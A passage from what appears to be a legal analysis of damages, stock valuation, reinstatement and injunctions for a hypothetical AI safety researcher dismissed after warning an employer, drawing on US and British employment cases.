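Shah also had good evidence that he would have waited. On the day he was dismissed he had asked to exercise his options, and days earlier he had offered to work as a consultant for stock and no salary. Most of his colleagues had also held their shares until the listing. The judges used a test from Moser v. Encore Capital (2012), in which a federal court in San Diego looked for evidence that the employee had planned to sell before knowing how the price would move.

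The ruling is narrow. Neither side had challenged the use of an average price, so the judges did not decide whether an average is the right measure. They held Skillz to its own expert's fallback figure because the company had offered no other figure for a later date.

### The price at breach

The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the valuation date in *Scully v. US Wats, Inc* (2001). US WATS, a Pennsylvania telephone company, hired Mark Scully as president for two years and gave him options on 850,000 shares at 75 cents. He could not resell the shares for a year after buying them. The company dismissed him without warning in December 1996, and the trial judge found that a main reason was that it had promised more stock than it could deliver. Scully tried to exercise his vested options on January 23, 1997, when the shares closed at $1.375, and the company refused.

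Scully claimed $1,078,125, using the prices of $2.00 and $2.06 on the first days he could have resold the shares. US WATS argued for $180,625, using the January price less 30% because buyers pay less for shares they cannot resell for a year. The trial judge used the January price with no discount and awarded $531,250, which the Third Circuit upheld. The award included 250,000 unvested options because they would have vested before Scully's two years were up.

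The appeals court thought Scully's dates gave him the benefit of hindsight. He had no convincing evidence that he would have sold on those days, and the price could as easily have fallen. His shares were also publicly traded, so the usual assumption that a victim can buy replacements was more realistic than in Shah's case. It was still not very realistic, because the replacement shares would have cost him $1,168,750, compared with $637,500 under his options.

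The same assumption would be even less realistic for R, who would have needed $8.3 million to replace the RSUs just after losing a salary. R would also have received the RSUs in instalments, not on the day of the dismissal. For both reasons, the price on each vesting date is a better measure of what R lost.

*Scully* does help R oppose a discount for restrictions on selling. A 30% discount for a lock-up would save R's company $2.49 million. However, the Third Circuit refused such a discount partly because subtracting the exercise price already undervalues an option, and that reason does not apply to RSUs. R's better argument is that most of the RSUs would have vested after the lock-up ended.

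### The highest price

Delaware courts often value lost stock at the highest price it reached during a reasonable period in which the holder could have sold. They reason that the company should bear the uncertainty about when the holder would have sold, because the company caused it. In Comrie v. Enterasys Networks (2003), the period was the 90 days after the employees could have exercised their options.

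Valuing lost stock at its highest price during a given period overpays employees on average, because almost nobody sells at the peak. It also gives the employee an incentive to argue for a longer period, which can raise the highest price but never lower it. The California court in Shah noted that Delaware uses this method in every contract case about stock, but left open whether California should.

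Many equity plans are governed by Delaware law, as Skillz's was. R could therefore ask for the highest price in a contract claim over cancelled vested options. The plan's choice of law would not govern a claim under a whistleblower statute, though a court could still use the same method.

Delaware has also applied this approach to people who kept their shares but could not sell them. In *Duncan v. TheraTx, Incorporated* (2001), a company had broken a merger agreement by suspending the registration that let stockholders trade their shares. The Supreme Court of Delaware measured damages as the difference between the highest price early in the suspension and the average price after it ended. A researcher wrongly shut out of a tender offer could claim damages measured the same way, if the contract gave a right to take part.

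### Option-pricing models

If the holder exercised an option today, it would pay the share price minus the exercise price. An option is normally worth more than that, because the holder can wait to see whether the price rises and does not have to buy if it falls. Models such as Black-Scholes estimate this extra value from the share price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price tends to move. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) reported that, as late as the mid-1990s, valuing lost options in employment cases meant simply projecting a price.

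Black-Scholes makes almost no difference to the value of R's options. With four years left and an interest rate of 4%, it gives about $80.44 per option instead of $80, because R was almost certain to exercise them.

The choice of valuation method matters a great deal to a recent recruit. Suppose a colleague has 100,000 options with an exercise price of $83 and is dismissed when the share price is also $83. Subtracting the exercise price from the share price gives a loss of zero. With the same four years and 4% interest, Black-Scholes values the options at about $3.0 million if the share price's annual volatility is 40%, and about $5.1 million if it is 80%. A newly listed company has little price history from which to estimate volatility, so the experts could easily disagree by that much. Either figure is closer to the truth than zero. Even a dismissal without cause destroys most of this value,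 because the colleague then has about 90 days to exercise the options instead of years.

### What the date does to R's award

Suppose R's RSUs vest in eight equal quarterly instalments, the last on the day of judgment. The table compares four valuation methods when the share price rises by $5 a quarter and when it falls by $5 a quarter.

| Price used for R's RSUs | Shares rise from $83 to $123 | Shares fall from $83 to $43 |
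|---|---|---|
| At dismissal | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| On each vesting date | $10.55m | $6.05m |
| Highest in the three months after each vesting date, up to judgment | $11.0m | $6.05m |
| At judgment | $12.3m | $4.3m |

The vesting-date method assumes that R sells each instalment as soon as it vests, and the judgment-date method assumes that R never sells. R could use past behaviour to support either assumption. If R has sold shares at every opportunity for three years, R will find it hard to argue for the judgment-date price after a boom, and the company will find it hard to insist on that price after a crash.

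Share prices can also move a long way within days, as Anthropic's did after its listing. Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). They fell another 8.5% the next day (Singh, *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*, 2026), and on November 24 they dropped below the offer price. That week's low was $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). By early December they had closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

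| Price | Per share | R's 100,000 RSUs | Doubled wages as a share of R's loss (dismissal without cause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $8.3m | 18% |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $9.7m | 15% |
| Second close, November 20 | $88.91 | $8.9m | 17% |
| Low of the following week | $73.85 | $7.4m | 20% |
| Close on November 30 | $106.45 | $10.6m | 14% |
| Early December close | $119.68 | $12.0m | 13% |

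The lowest and highest of these values differ by about $4.6 million, nearly three times R's doubled wages. Terrats (2026) argues in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that "two whiplash weeks" are the wrong way to judge the listing. They are an equally poor way to set damages. An award based on eight vesting dates over two years, or on an average over several months, depends much less on one day's trading.

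### A percentage for a lost chance

British courts often deal with uncertainty by awarding a percentage. In Chaplin v Hicks (1911), an actress had reached the last 50 in a contest for 12 theatre engagements, but the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final selection. She could not show that she would have won, but she recovered damages for the lost chance. Employment tribunals have reasoned similarly since Polkey v AE Dayton Services (1987). If there was a 30% chance that the employer would have fairly dismissed the employee anyway, the tribunal can reduce the compensation by 30%.

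Suppose one in five researchers at R's company leaves within two years, at an even rate. Applying the chance of leaving to each instalment separately values the RSUs at about $7.37 million. A tribunal that instead cut their total value by a fifth would award $6.64 million, which is too little, because a researcher who leaves after 21 months has already received seven of the eight instalments.

American tribunals more often decide whether the employee would have stayed, and resolve doubts against the employer. This is better for R, who would probably receive the full $8.3 million. It can be worse for someone at a small startup with a 30% chance of success, because an American court might call the loss speculative and award nothing, while a British tribunal could award 30% of the loss. Percentage awards have some American support. In Doll v. Brown (1996), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh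 Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, suggested them for employees who had lost a chance of promotion.

Whichever approach a court uses, it should not make a separate deduction for the chance that a listed company will fail. The share price already reflects that risk, so the deduction would count it twice.

### The Gitpod claim

A pending British case may test how large an award a tribunal will make. Shannon Burns joined Gitpod, a software company that OpenAI now owns, as vice-president of engineering in January 2023, on a salary of £220,000 and a bonus of £78,000. She lost her job that June, and a tribunal ruled in 2025 that the dismissal was disability discrimination. She is asking for £76,071,992, according to Tech Times UK's *Tech VP Sacked After Sleeping in Sauna Can Now Pursue £76M Claim* (2026).

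In 2026 Gitpod asked the Birmingham Employment Tribunal to make Burns pay a £1,000 deposit if she wanted to pursue more than £1 million, arguing that her claim for anything above that amount had little reasonable prospect of success. The tribunal refused, which means only that the larger claim is not obviously hopeless. It has not yet awarded anything, and the reported record award by a British employment tribunal is £4.58 million.

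Equity probably accounts for less of the claim than the OpenAI connection suggests, although the published figures do not list it separately. More than £59 million is for future losses, which include both salary and the stock Burns says she would have earned over a long career in technology. She reportedly holds 0.85% of Gitpod. The judge said this stake could be worth £2.6 million at a sale price of £302 million, and perhaps £21 million over four years. Even the higher figure is about 28% of the claim.

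The case is not about whistleblowing, but British law does not cap compensation for either kind of dismissal. If the tribunal awards a substantial sum for stock that later employers would have granted, R could cite the decision in a British claim. R's own claim would be much less ambitious, because it is for a fixed number of RSUs that the company had already granted.

### A company that is still private at trial

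Shah was fortunate that his trial took place in September 2021, nine months after Skillz listed. At a 2019 trial, the best evidence of a market price would have been the 96-cent private sale, at which his options were worth about $32,500. The Third Circuit saw a similar problem in *Scully* and warned that shares would be especially difficult to value at the end of a sale restriction if the restriction ended after the trial. A quick hearing gets a dismissed researcher paid sooner, but the award can be far smaller if the company is still private.

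If R's company were still private, the court would have several imperfect prices to choose from. A 409A valuation is probably too low. The price in the latest funding round is probably too high, because investors usually buy preferred shares, which are paid out before employees' common shares if the company is sold. The price in a recent tender offer is normally the best evidence, because employees have sold shares at it. If the 409A valuation were $45 a share and the tender price $83, R's RSUs would be worth $4.5 million at the first price and $8.3 million at the second.

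Tender prices can go out of date. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that OpenAI is caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round. If OpenAI had to accept one, the price in its August 2026 share sale would overstate what a researcher had lost.

An employer that holds regular tender offers also has an argument that Skillz lacked. If former employees can sell every year, the company can argue that its shares have a market and that the court should therefore use the price at dismissal. R could accept that if the court used the tender price rather than a tax appraisal, but R would lose any growth between the dismissal and the trial.

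The RSUs are also harder to value if they vest only when the company lists or is sold. If the court thinks there is a 75% chance of that happening in time, multiplying $8.3 million by 75% gives $6.2 million. The right reduction is probably smaller, because a company is most likely to stay private when its business is going badly, and the tender price already reflects some of the risk that the business will go badly.

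### A company whose stock has collapsed

Now suppose R's company has listed, but its shares fall from $83 to $5 soon after the dismissal and are still at $5 at judgment. R's lost RSUs are worth $8.3 million at the dismissal price, but $0.5 million at the price on the vesting date or at judgment. If the company also cancelled R's vested options, that adds a loss of $8.0 million valued at dismissal, but only $0.2 million valued at judgment.

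The company will say that R would have suffered the same losses as everyone else, and for the RSUs this is largely right. R could not have sold them before they vested, so an award of $8.3 million would leave R far better off than colleagues who stayed.

The vested options are different because R could have exercised them and sold the shares before the fall, unless a lock-up prevented it. R's habits and the sales of colleagues in a similar position are useful evidence here too. If neither shows whether R would have sold, a court should lean toward the earlier price, because the company made it impossible to know what R would have done and should not profit from a fall in its own shares after wrongly cancelling the options. Under Delaware's method, R would receive at least $8.0 million.

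Skillz's shares lost more than 95% of their mid-2021 value by the end of 2022. If the trial had taken place a year or so later, the company would have had good reason to argue for the latest available price, and Shah for an earlier one.

### Stock from a new employer

A court that deducts a new employer's salary from back pay would be inconsistent if it ignored the new employer's stock, because R could not have worked for both companies at once. On the earlier figures, a new job after six months might bring R $0.75 million to $1.5 million of vested stock before judgment. Deducting it would reduce the RSU claim from $8.3 million to between $6.8 million and $7.55 million.

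The deduction should cover only stock that vests in the period for which R is claiming, and the court should value that stock by the same method as R's old RSUs. Suppose R receives $1.125 million of the new employer's stock, valued at the grant date, and its price then triples. If the court values the old RSUs on their vesting dates, it should deduct the new stock's value at vesting, which could be up to $3.4 million. If it values the old RSUs at dismissal, it should ignore later growth in the new stock too. Otherwise only one party benefits from rising prices. If the new stock is in a private company and R cannot sell it, the court should value it cautiously.

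New stock should not reduce the claim for vested options, because R had already earned them and could have kept them while working for someone else.

R must make reasonable efforts to find work. In Ford Motor Co. v. EEOC (1982), the Supreme Court said that an employee who refuses a substantially equivalent job gives up further back pay. R's old job paid $400,000 a year in salary and, at $83 a share, another $4.15 million a year in vesting stock. A job with the same salary and no stock is hard to call equivalent, so R should be able to turn it down. But if nobody in the industry offers new hires that much stock, the company can fairly object that this reasoning would let R refuse every available job.

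### Interest

Interest compensates R for waiting, and the right amount depends on the valuation date. If the court values all the RSUs at dismissal, two years of simple interest at 7% raises the total from $8.3 million to about $9.46 million. If it values each instalment on its vesting date and the price stays at $83, R has waited less than a year on average, so interest at the same rate is only about $0.51 million. If it uses the price on the day of judgment, it should add no interest on the stock, since that price already includes any growth R missed.

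If the company pays no dividends, a court should reduce the value of RSUs that would vest after judgment only for the chance that R would have left before they vested. Courts normally discount future salary for time as well, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. But today's share price is already what buyers will pay for a share they may hold for years, so the court should not discount it again for time.

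### Tax

An award can put several years' income into one tax year, so more of it is taxed at higher rates. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, lists the choice between measuring losses before tax and after tax as a common issue in its guide to damages experts.

For R, this effect is small, about $50,000 at 2026 rates for a single person. Without the dismissal, R would have had about $4.55 million of income in each of two years and paid the top federal rate of 37% on most of it. If R instead has no income for two years and then receives $9.1 million at once, R benefits from the lower brackets and the standard deduction once instead of twice.

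A lower-paid colleague loses much more in proportion. Suppose the colleague would have received $250,000 a year in salary and stock for four years, and instead gets $1 million in one year. Total federal income tax rises from about $205,000 to about $320,000. Because a payment to cover the increase is also taxable, the company would have to add about $182,000 to leave the colleague no worse off.

In Clemens v. CenturyLink (2017), a discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit held that judges have discretion to increase back pay to offset the extra tax an employee owes on a lump sum. British tribunals routinely increase awards to account for tax.

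R could lose far more if the award is taxed as ordinary income instead of capital gains. With incentive stock options, a type of employee option, a holder who keeps the shares long enough pays the long-term capital gains rate, which is at most 20%. If R's options qualified, the tax on an $8.0 million gain would be $1.6 million, leaving $6.4 million. An award for lost pay normally counts as ordinary income. At 37%, R would pay $2.96 million on an award of the same size and keep $5.04 million.

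The court would have to award about $10.2 million for the options to leave R with the same $6.4 million. R would need to show that the options qualified and that holding the shares had been a realistic plan. Clemens concerned several years of back pay received at once, so R would also have to persuade the court to extend it to the loss of a lower tax rate.

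## Getting the job or the vesting schedule back

A court can avoid most of the trouble of pricing R's stock by ordering the company to restore it. If a judge reinstates R, counts the time away as time worked and restores the original vesting dates, R receives 100,000 shares, whatever they are worth. If the company is still private, nobody has to choose between a tax appraisal and a tender offer price. If the RSUs depend on a stock exchange listing, R gets them back with the same condition, and the court doesn't have to estimate the chance of a listing.

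Reinstatement also covers losses that are hard to prove as damages. R becomes eligible again for yearly grants and tender offers, and because R can keep working there, nobody has to guess how long R would have stayed.

If the company delivers all of R's shares on the day of judgment, R receives shares worth that day's price, just as if the court had chosen that day as the valuation date. R gains from the delay if the price has risen. In the earlier example of shares falling by $5 a quarter, R would receive $1.75 million less than from selling each instalment as it vested, and would need damages to make up the difference. An order issued before the vesting dates avoids this problem.

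### What the order has to specify

Sarbanes-Oxley provides for reinstatement with the seniority the employee would have had without the retaliation, and AWPA would do the same. R can argue that seniority includes the length of service required for stock to vest. The company can reply that seniority is about promotions and layoffs, and that its stock plan requires continuous employment.

A judge can prevent that argument by addressing the stock expressly in the order. The order should state the number of RSUs, adjusted for any share split, and the date each instalment vests. It should set a deadline for the company to deliver any shares whose vesting dates have passed, and say that the absence was not a break in service. If the company cancelled R's vested options, the order should revive them at the same $3 exercise price and give R a new period to exercise them.

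The Labor Department has restored stock rights in this way at least once. In *Hobby v. Georgia Power Company* (2001), its Administrative Review Board ordered that Marvin Hobby, a nuclear manager, be "restored fully to all retirement, pension and stock option benefits". Georgia Power's plan let employees buy more shares at a fixed price the longer they stayed, so Hobby's loss, like R's, came from missing years of service. But the Board did not list the options or their dates, and Georgia Power had not challenged this part of the award. R can cite the case as an example, but it does not settle whether an employer that disputes the return of unvested stock must restore it.

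The U.S. Department of Labor has also ordered cash compensation for lost stock options. In 2013 it ordered CDTI, a maker of emission control systems, to pay its former chief financial officer more than $486,000 for lost wages, bonuses, stock options and severance. A cash award raises the valuation problems that reinstatement avoids.

The order also has to describe the job. If the old one no longer exists, the employer can offer a comparable one, which gives it a chance to offer something worse. The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* reports that in DeFord v. Tennessee Valley Authority (1984), the Secretary of Labor required the employer to ask a judge to approve any substitute job and to explain its duties, responsibilities, location and working conditions. Hobby's order also required Georgia Power to provide any training he needed and to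 remove negative material about the dismissal from his file. AccessWDUN's *Court orders Georgia Power to pay whistleblower millions* (2002) reported that the company had to send every employee a letter welcoming him back.

Hobby wanted to return at a higher grade because he had been rising quickly before his dismissal. The Board put him back at his old grade because he had not shown a predictable path to promotion. R should likewise expect the old job and the old grants, not the larger grants that might have come with a promotion.

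### Hostility, a filled post and lost trust

Reinstatement is the normal remedy under Sarbanes-Oxley and the nuclear whistleblower law, but employers often argue that it is impractical. Georgia Power argued that Hobby's skills were out of date, that its executives would not trust someone who had sued them, and that it had abolished his post. The Board answered that his skills were out of date because the company had dismissed him, and that some bad feeling follows almost every lawsuit. If bad feeling were enough to prevent reinstatement, an employer could avoid reinstating any employee it resented. The Board refused to make Georgia Power rebuild Hobby's old department, but ordered the company to give him an equivalent senior job.

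In *Georgia Power Company v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court upheld the order reinstating Hobby more than twelve years after the dismissal. By then, everyone involved in the retaliation had left the company, which made Hobby's return much easier to defend.

In February 2005 a Labor Department judge ordered Cardinal Bankshares, a small bank in Virginia, to reinstate David Welch, the chief financial officer it had dismissed in 2002 after he raised concerns about its accounts. WilmerHale's *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Wins Reinstatement and Monetary Damages* explains that Welch would have had to report to a chief executive and directors who had openly criticised him, and displace a successor who had done nothing wrong. The judge thought such hostility was normal in a whistleblower case, and that if he refused reinstatement, other corporate officers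 would conclude that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them. He also found that the successor had probably known about Welch's claim to the job.

The bank refused to comply, and Welch never benefited from the order. In 2007 the Administrative Review Board decided that the law had not protected his reports. One of them concerned $195,000 of recovered loans that the bank had counted as income, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*. PLANSPONSOR's *4th Circuit Denies Job Reinstatement for Whistleblower* reports that the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, agreed. Because the decision was based on what Welch had reported, the judge's reasons for reinstating a senior executive are still useful to R, though they do not bind other judges.

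A large AI company can usually find another research job for R, so the fact that R's old post has been filled should be a weak objection to reinstatement. Lost trust is a stronger objection, because R would need access to unreleased models and did copy confidential files. In Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies (2005), an employer called two reinstated employees a security risk only after the initial ruling went against it. According to the Department of Labor, the judge treated the alleged risk as one factor, not an automatic reason to suspend the reinstatement order. R's employer cited the laptop when it dismissed R, so a judge would probably take its concern more seriously.

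### Front pay instead of the job

Julio Perez, the chemist who won $1.6 million from Progenics, also asked for his job back. Judge Loretta Preska granted him front pay instead (*Perez v. Progenics Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, S.D.N.Y. 2016). According to the National Law Review, she found "manifest hostility" between the two sides, and the chief executive had been contemptuous toward Perez at trial.

The front pay of about $2.7 million, or about $325,000 a year, covered the period from the verdict, when Perez was 58, until he reached 66 and a half. Preska accepted that he had looked for comparable work for more than seven years and had poor prospects, partly because of what Progenics had done. She also relied on an earlier decision under which courts assume that a dismissed employee would have stayed until the normal retirement age, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

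A researcher in their thirties should not expect front pay covering the next three decades. In Hagman v. Washington Mutual Bank (2006), the employee was in her forties, and the judge assumed that her career would recover in ten years and awarded her $642,941. R could probably find another well-paid job much sooner, so front pay for lost salary might be close to zero.

So it matters whether front pay includes stock. Radical Compliance's *Another Front in Retaliation Risk* speculates that an executive with stock options could win far more front pay than Perez. This is commentary rather than a ruling, but there is a good argument for it. Front pay replaces reinstatement, and a reinstated employee would receive the stock. If front pay excluded stock, a company could save millions by being so hostile that a judge would not reinstate the employee.

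The assumption that helped Perez also helps a dismissed researcher. If a judge can assume that a chemist would have stayed for another eight years, it should be easier to assume that a researcher would have stayed for two, especially with a large grant about to vest.

All of R's RSUs vest before a judgment at the end of year 2. But suppose a colleague's 100,000 RSUs vest in equal quarterly instalments over four years, and the court reaches judgment after two. The remaining 50,000 are worth $4.15 million at $83 a share, or about $3.68 million after allowing for the same one-in-five chance of leaving within two years. A reinstated colleague would receive these shares as they vested, but one awarded front pay for salary alone could get nothing for them.

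Sometimes the employee does not want to go back. Hagman refused Washington Mutual's offer to reinstate her because she would still have had to deal with the manager who had threatened her and caused her dismissal. The judge thought her refusal was reasonable and awarded front pay. R would take a risk by refusing a similar offer. In Ford Motor Co. v. EEOC, the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of discrimination in hiring could stop further back pay by offering the job, even without backdated seniority. R's company might therefore offer the old job without the old RSUs. R could answer, as with a new employer's offer, that a job without the stock is not equivalent to the old one.

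### An injunction before the trial

By the time a court enters judgment, R may have missed every vesting date. An injunction can put R back on the schedule much sooner, and section 1107.1 makes one easier to get than usual. Courts are normally reluctant to reinstate someone before trial because they can award lost pay later. Before doing so, they consider how likely the employee is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

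Subdivision (h) of the section, as FindLaw prints it, lets R petition the superior court in a county where the violation took place or where the company does business. R must serve notice of the petition on the company. The court "shall" then issue appropriate relief if R shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is just and proper, the judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. As evidence, a few of R's colleagues could testify that they have stopped raising concerns since the dismissal.

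Temporary relief lasts until a court or the Labor Commissioner decides the case, unless the judge sets another date. The judge can then issue a permanent injunction. If courts decide that section 1107.1 gives no damages, a permanent order to reinstate R and restore the RSUs would still be worth $8.3 million in stock.

Under subdivision (i), an appeal does not suspend the injunction. California normally suspends an order requiring a party to act, such as by rehiring someone, as soon as that party appeals. Without subdivision (i), R could win in month 2 and still miss every vesting date while the company appealed.

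In 2017, SB 306 added almost identical rules to California's general whistleblower law. The law firm Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) warned employers that they might have to take back an employee and work with them for many months while the case continued. The equivalent provision, Labor Code section 1102.62, also keeps the order in force during an appeal (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Judges' past readings of that section are the best guide to how they will read SB 53.

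One such reading is in Rulings.law's *Plaintiff Patricia Kears's Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2023), a tentative ruling by a California trial judge. Kears, a human resources analyst at a public mental health agency, told its governing board that the agency was unlawfully recovering sign-on bonuses from departing employees' final pay. The agency later put her on paid leave while it investigated her for insubordination and misuse of confidential records.

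The judge found no controlling decision on what "reasonable cause" means. He decided that Kears had to show that her report had more likely than not contributed to the agency's decision, but did not have to show a reasonable probability of winning the whole case. She had not connected her report to the decision, so he refused the injunction.

That interpretation would require an employee to prove, at the start of the case and before seeing the employer's internal messages, nearly everything they have to prove in the first step at trial. "Reasonable cause to believe" seems to require less. The ruling does not bind other judges. R's evidence may be enough even under this interpretation, since R gave a written warning and lost the job six weeks later.

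The court also acted quickly. Kears applied on February 27, won a partial temporary order the next day, and had her full hearing on March 23. If R finds a lawyer quickly, R could realistically get an order in the second month.

R's main difficulty would be the laptop, because a temporary injunction does not stop the company from dismissing someone for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company will say that copying confidential files is unrelated, and may threaten to dismiss R again as soon as R returns. R can reply that the trial will decide whether the company really dismissed R for copying the files, so the company should not act on that reason again before then. The judge could state this in the order.

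California courts also normally require a person who wins an injunction to post security for the other side's losses in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. If shares worth millions are about to vest, the company may ask for more security than R can afford. A judge could reduce the risk by letting the RSUs vest on time but keeping the shares in a blocked account until the trial. R would not lose the shares, but could not sell them if the price fell.

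### What R keeps, month by month

R's RSUs vest in eight instalments of 12,500, the first in month 3 and the last in month 24. The table assumes a constant price of $83 and an order that restores only future vesting dates.

| When the order takes effect | Instalments already missed | Salary missed, if R has no other work | RSUs that still vest on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | none | $0.07m | 100,000 ($8.3m) |
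| Month 4 | 1 ($1.04m) | $0.13m | 87,500 ($7.26m) |
| Month 14 | 4 ($4.15m) | $0.47m | 50,000 ($4.15m) |
| Month 48 | 8 ($8.3m) | $1.6m | none |

An injunction in month 2 saves all the RSUs. It also comes within the roughly 90 days R has to exercise the vested options. If the judge orders the company to treat R as an employee again, R no longer has to raise up to $3.3 million to keep them. An order in month 4 may be too late for the options unless the judge expressly revives them. A two-month delay could therefore cost R one instalment of RSUs worth $1.04 million and options worth $8.0 million.

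If R has no injunction and the court enters judgment at the end of year 4, every vesting date will have passed. R must then persuade the court either to restore all eight instalments or to award their value. R may also have missed new grants. If the company would have given R $1 million of RSUs at the end of each year, vesting evenly over four years, another $1.5 million would have vested by the date of judgment.

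### Preliminary orders from the Labor Department

A researcher who has reported suspected securities fraud can seek early reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley without going to court. If the Labor Department's investigators find reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, the department issues a preliminary order of reinstatement. The employer can object and ask for a hearing, but the order is supposed to take effect immediately. In Brock v. Roadway Express (1987), which concerned a similar law for truck drivers, the Supreme Court held that the department could order reinstatement without first holding a full hearing, as long as the employer knew the substance of the evidence and had a chance to respond.

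Some employers refuse to obey reinstatement orders. Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch worked at Exxon Mobil and believed the company had overstated the value of its production in one oil-producing region by about $20 billion. They objected internally, and Exxon dismissed them in late 2020. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024), in October 2022 the Department of Labor ordered Exxon to reinstate them, but Exxon did not. They asked a federal court to enforce the order, and the judge ruled that he had no power to do so.

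While their appeal was pending, Gulden and Burch moved their main case from the department to federal court, as Sarbanes-Oxley allows. The department then closed its own case, which ended the preliminary order. In October 2024 the Third Circuit held there was nothing left to enforce and set aside the lower court's ruling, without deciding whether federal judges can enforce such orders. R could face the same choice between keeping a preliminary order that the company ignores and taking the case to a jury.

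Judges disagree about the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley. The truck drivers' law expressly lets courts enforce preliminary orders, but Sarbanes-Oxley is less clear. A judge refused to enforce Welch's order in 2006 partly for this reason. In May 2010, a Tennessee judge took the opposite view and ordered a bank to take back its former chief financial officer. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and nearby states, suspended that order six days later, and the officer eventually decided he did not want the job. *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, describes a "growing chorus" of trial judges who refuse to enforce these orders.

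The Labor Department's own judges can't enforce reinstatement. In Windhauser v. Trane, one of them fined an employer for ignoring a preliminary reinstatement order, but the Administrative Review Board cancelled the fine in 2007 because only federal courts could enforce such orders.

An order may come too late for R even if the employer obeys it. The order against Exxon came at least 21 months after the dismissals, and by then seven of R's eight instalments would have lapsed. Section 1107.1 offers R a better route, because the superior court issues the injunction itself and can punish a company that disobeys.

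### Interim relief in Britain

British whistleblowers can also ask for early relief, but they must apply within seven days after the dismissal. The employment tribunal has to decide whether the employee is likely to win at the full hearing. Judges have interpreted "likely" as a "pretty good chance", which means more than 51%. That test is harder to meet than reasonable cause, and R might fail it because of the laptop.

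If R passes, the tribunal first asks whether the company will take R back. If the company refuses, the tribunal can order the employment contract to continue until the final decision for the purposes of pay, other benefits, seniority and length of service. R would not have to work, and would normally keep the pay even if R lost the case.

The reference to length of service should help R's RSUs continue to vest. But American parent companies often grant stock to British staff under a separate agreement. An order against the British subsidiary may not bind the parent, so R should ask the tribunal to deal with the stock expressly.

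### Paid but shut out

American employers can sometimes make a similar arrangement. Under a Labor Department rule described in Crowell & Moring's *OSHA Revises Its Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Rules Impacting Public Companies*, the department can order "economic reinstatement", in which the employee receives the same pay and benefits as before the dismissal but does not return to work. For R, this could be worth almost as much as the job if the benefits include continued vesting. A company worried about its files might also prefer this to having R back at work.

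But it does not put a safety researcher back in a position to notice dangers. The company could reach much the same result after an ordinary reinstatement by giving R a desk and a salary but denying R access to unreleased models and leaving R out of meetings on release decisions. R's colleagues would learn that they might keep their stock after giving a warning but could still lose their work. The Administrative Review Board valued reinstatement partly because an employee's return shows colleagues that the law protects them.

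A judge can reduce this risk by listing R's access and duties in the order. In McCafferty v. Centerior Energy (1996), the Board made a nuclear company remove the flags that barred reinstated workers from its sites. A similar order for R could require access to particular test systems, unreleased models and safety review meetings. Making managers listen to R would be harder, and judges are reluctant to supervise a company's internal decisions in that much detail.

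R could also bring a new retaliation claim. In Kears's case, the judge accepted that paid leave can count as retaliation, citing an earlier decision about an employee removed for months from a "highly desirable position". But if R is still receiving a salary and vesting stock, R has little lost pay to claim and would do better to ask for another injunction restoring the access.

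## Adding punitive damages and civil penalties

Back pay and restored stock cost the company roughly what it would have paid R anyway. The law can make retaliation cost more by adding punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the loss to punish and deter, or a civil penalty, which is a fine set by statute.

### Which claims allow punitive damages

Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank provides punitive damages, but Dodd-Frank doubles back pay. An employee who wins does not have to prove malice to receive the doubled award, but the doubling applies only to losses that count as back pay.

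Congress usually says explicitly when a whistleblower law allows punitive damages. Railway workers such as Cody Ziparo can claim up to $250,000 in punitive damages. Littler's *OSHA Issues Revised Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2015) explains that Labor Department investigators use that limit, which appears in several statutes, as a benchmark for their own awards. Of the environmental statutes, only the Safe Drinking Water Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act allow punitive damages, according to PEER's *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*. AWPA does not mention punitive damages, so R would probably receive none under it, even though the bill allows other appropriate remedies.

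California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows punitive damages for "the breach of an obligation not arising from contract". R's claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy qualifies. It is less settled whether a claim under section 1102.5 qualifies, which is one reason employees usually bring both claims.

A contract claim doesn't qualify. If the company cancels R's vested options and R sues only under the stock plan, as Gautam Shah did, R recovers their value and nothing more. R should therefore also claim the options as a loss caused by the unlawful dismissal.

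### Malice and managing agents

To get punitive damages, R has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice means conduct intended to injure someone, or despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of their rights or safety. A jury could decide that R's warning was a substantial reason for the dismissal and still refuse punitive damages if it thinks the managers were also sincerely angry about the laptop. R's position would be much stronger if R had a message from the day after the warning with instructions to search R's files for a reason to dismiss R.

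R must also connect the malice to someone senior. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or later approved the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' rights or safety. The California Supreme Court explained who counts as a managing agent in *White v. Ultramar, Inc* (1999). Thomas White, an assistant manager at a convenience store, testified for a former colleague at an unemployment hearing. The company dismissed him the same day, officially for taking a soda without paying. The jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

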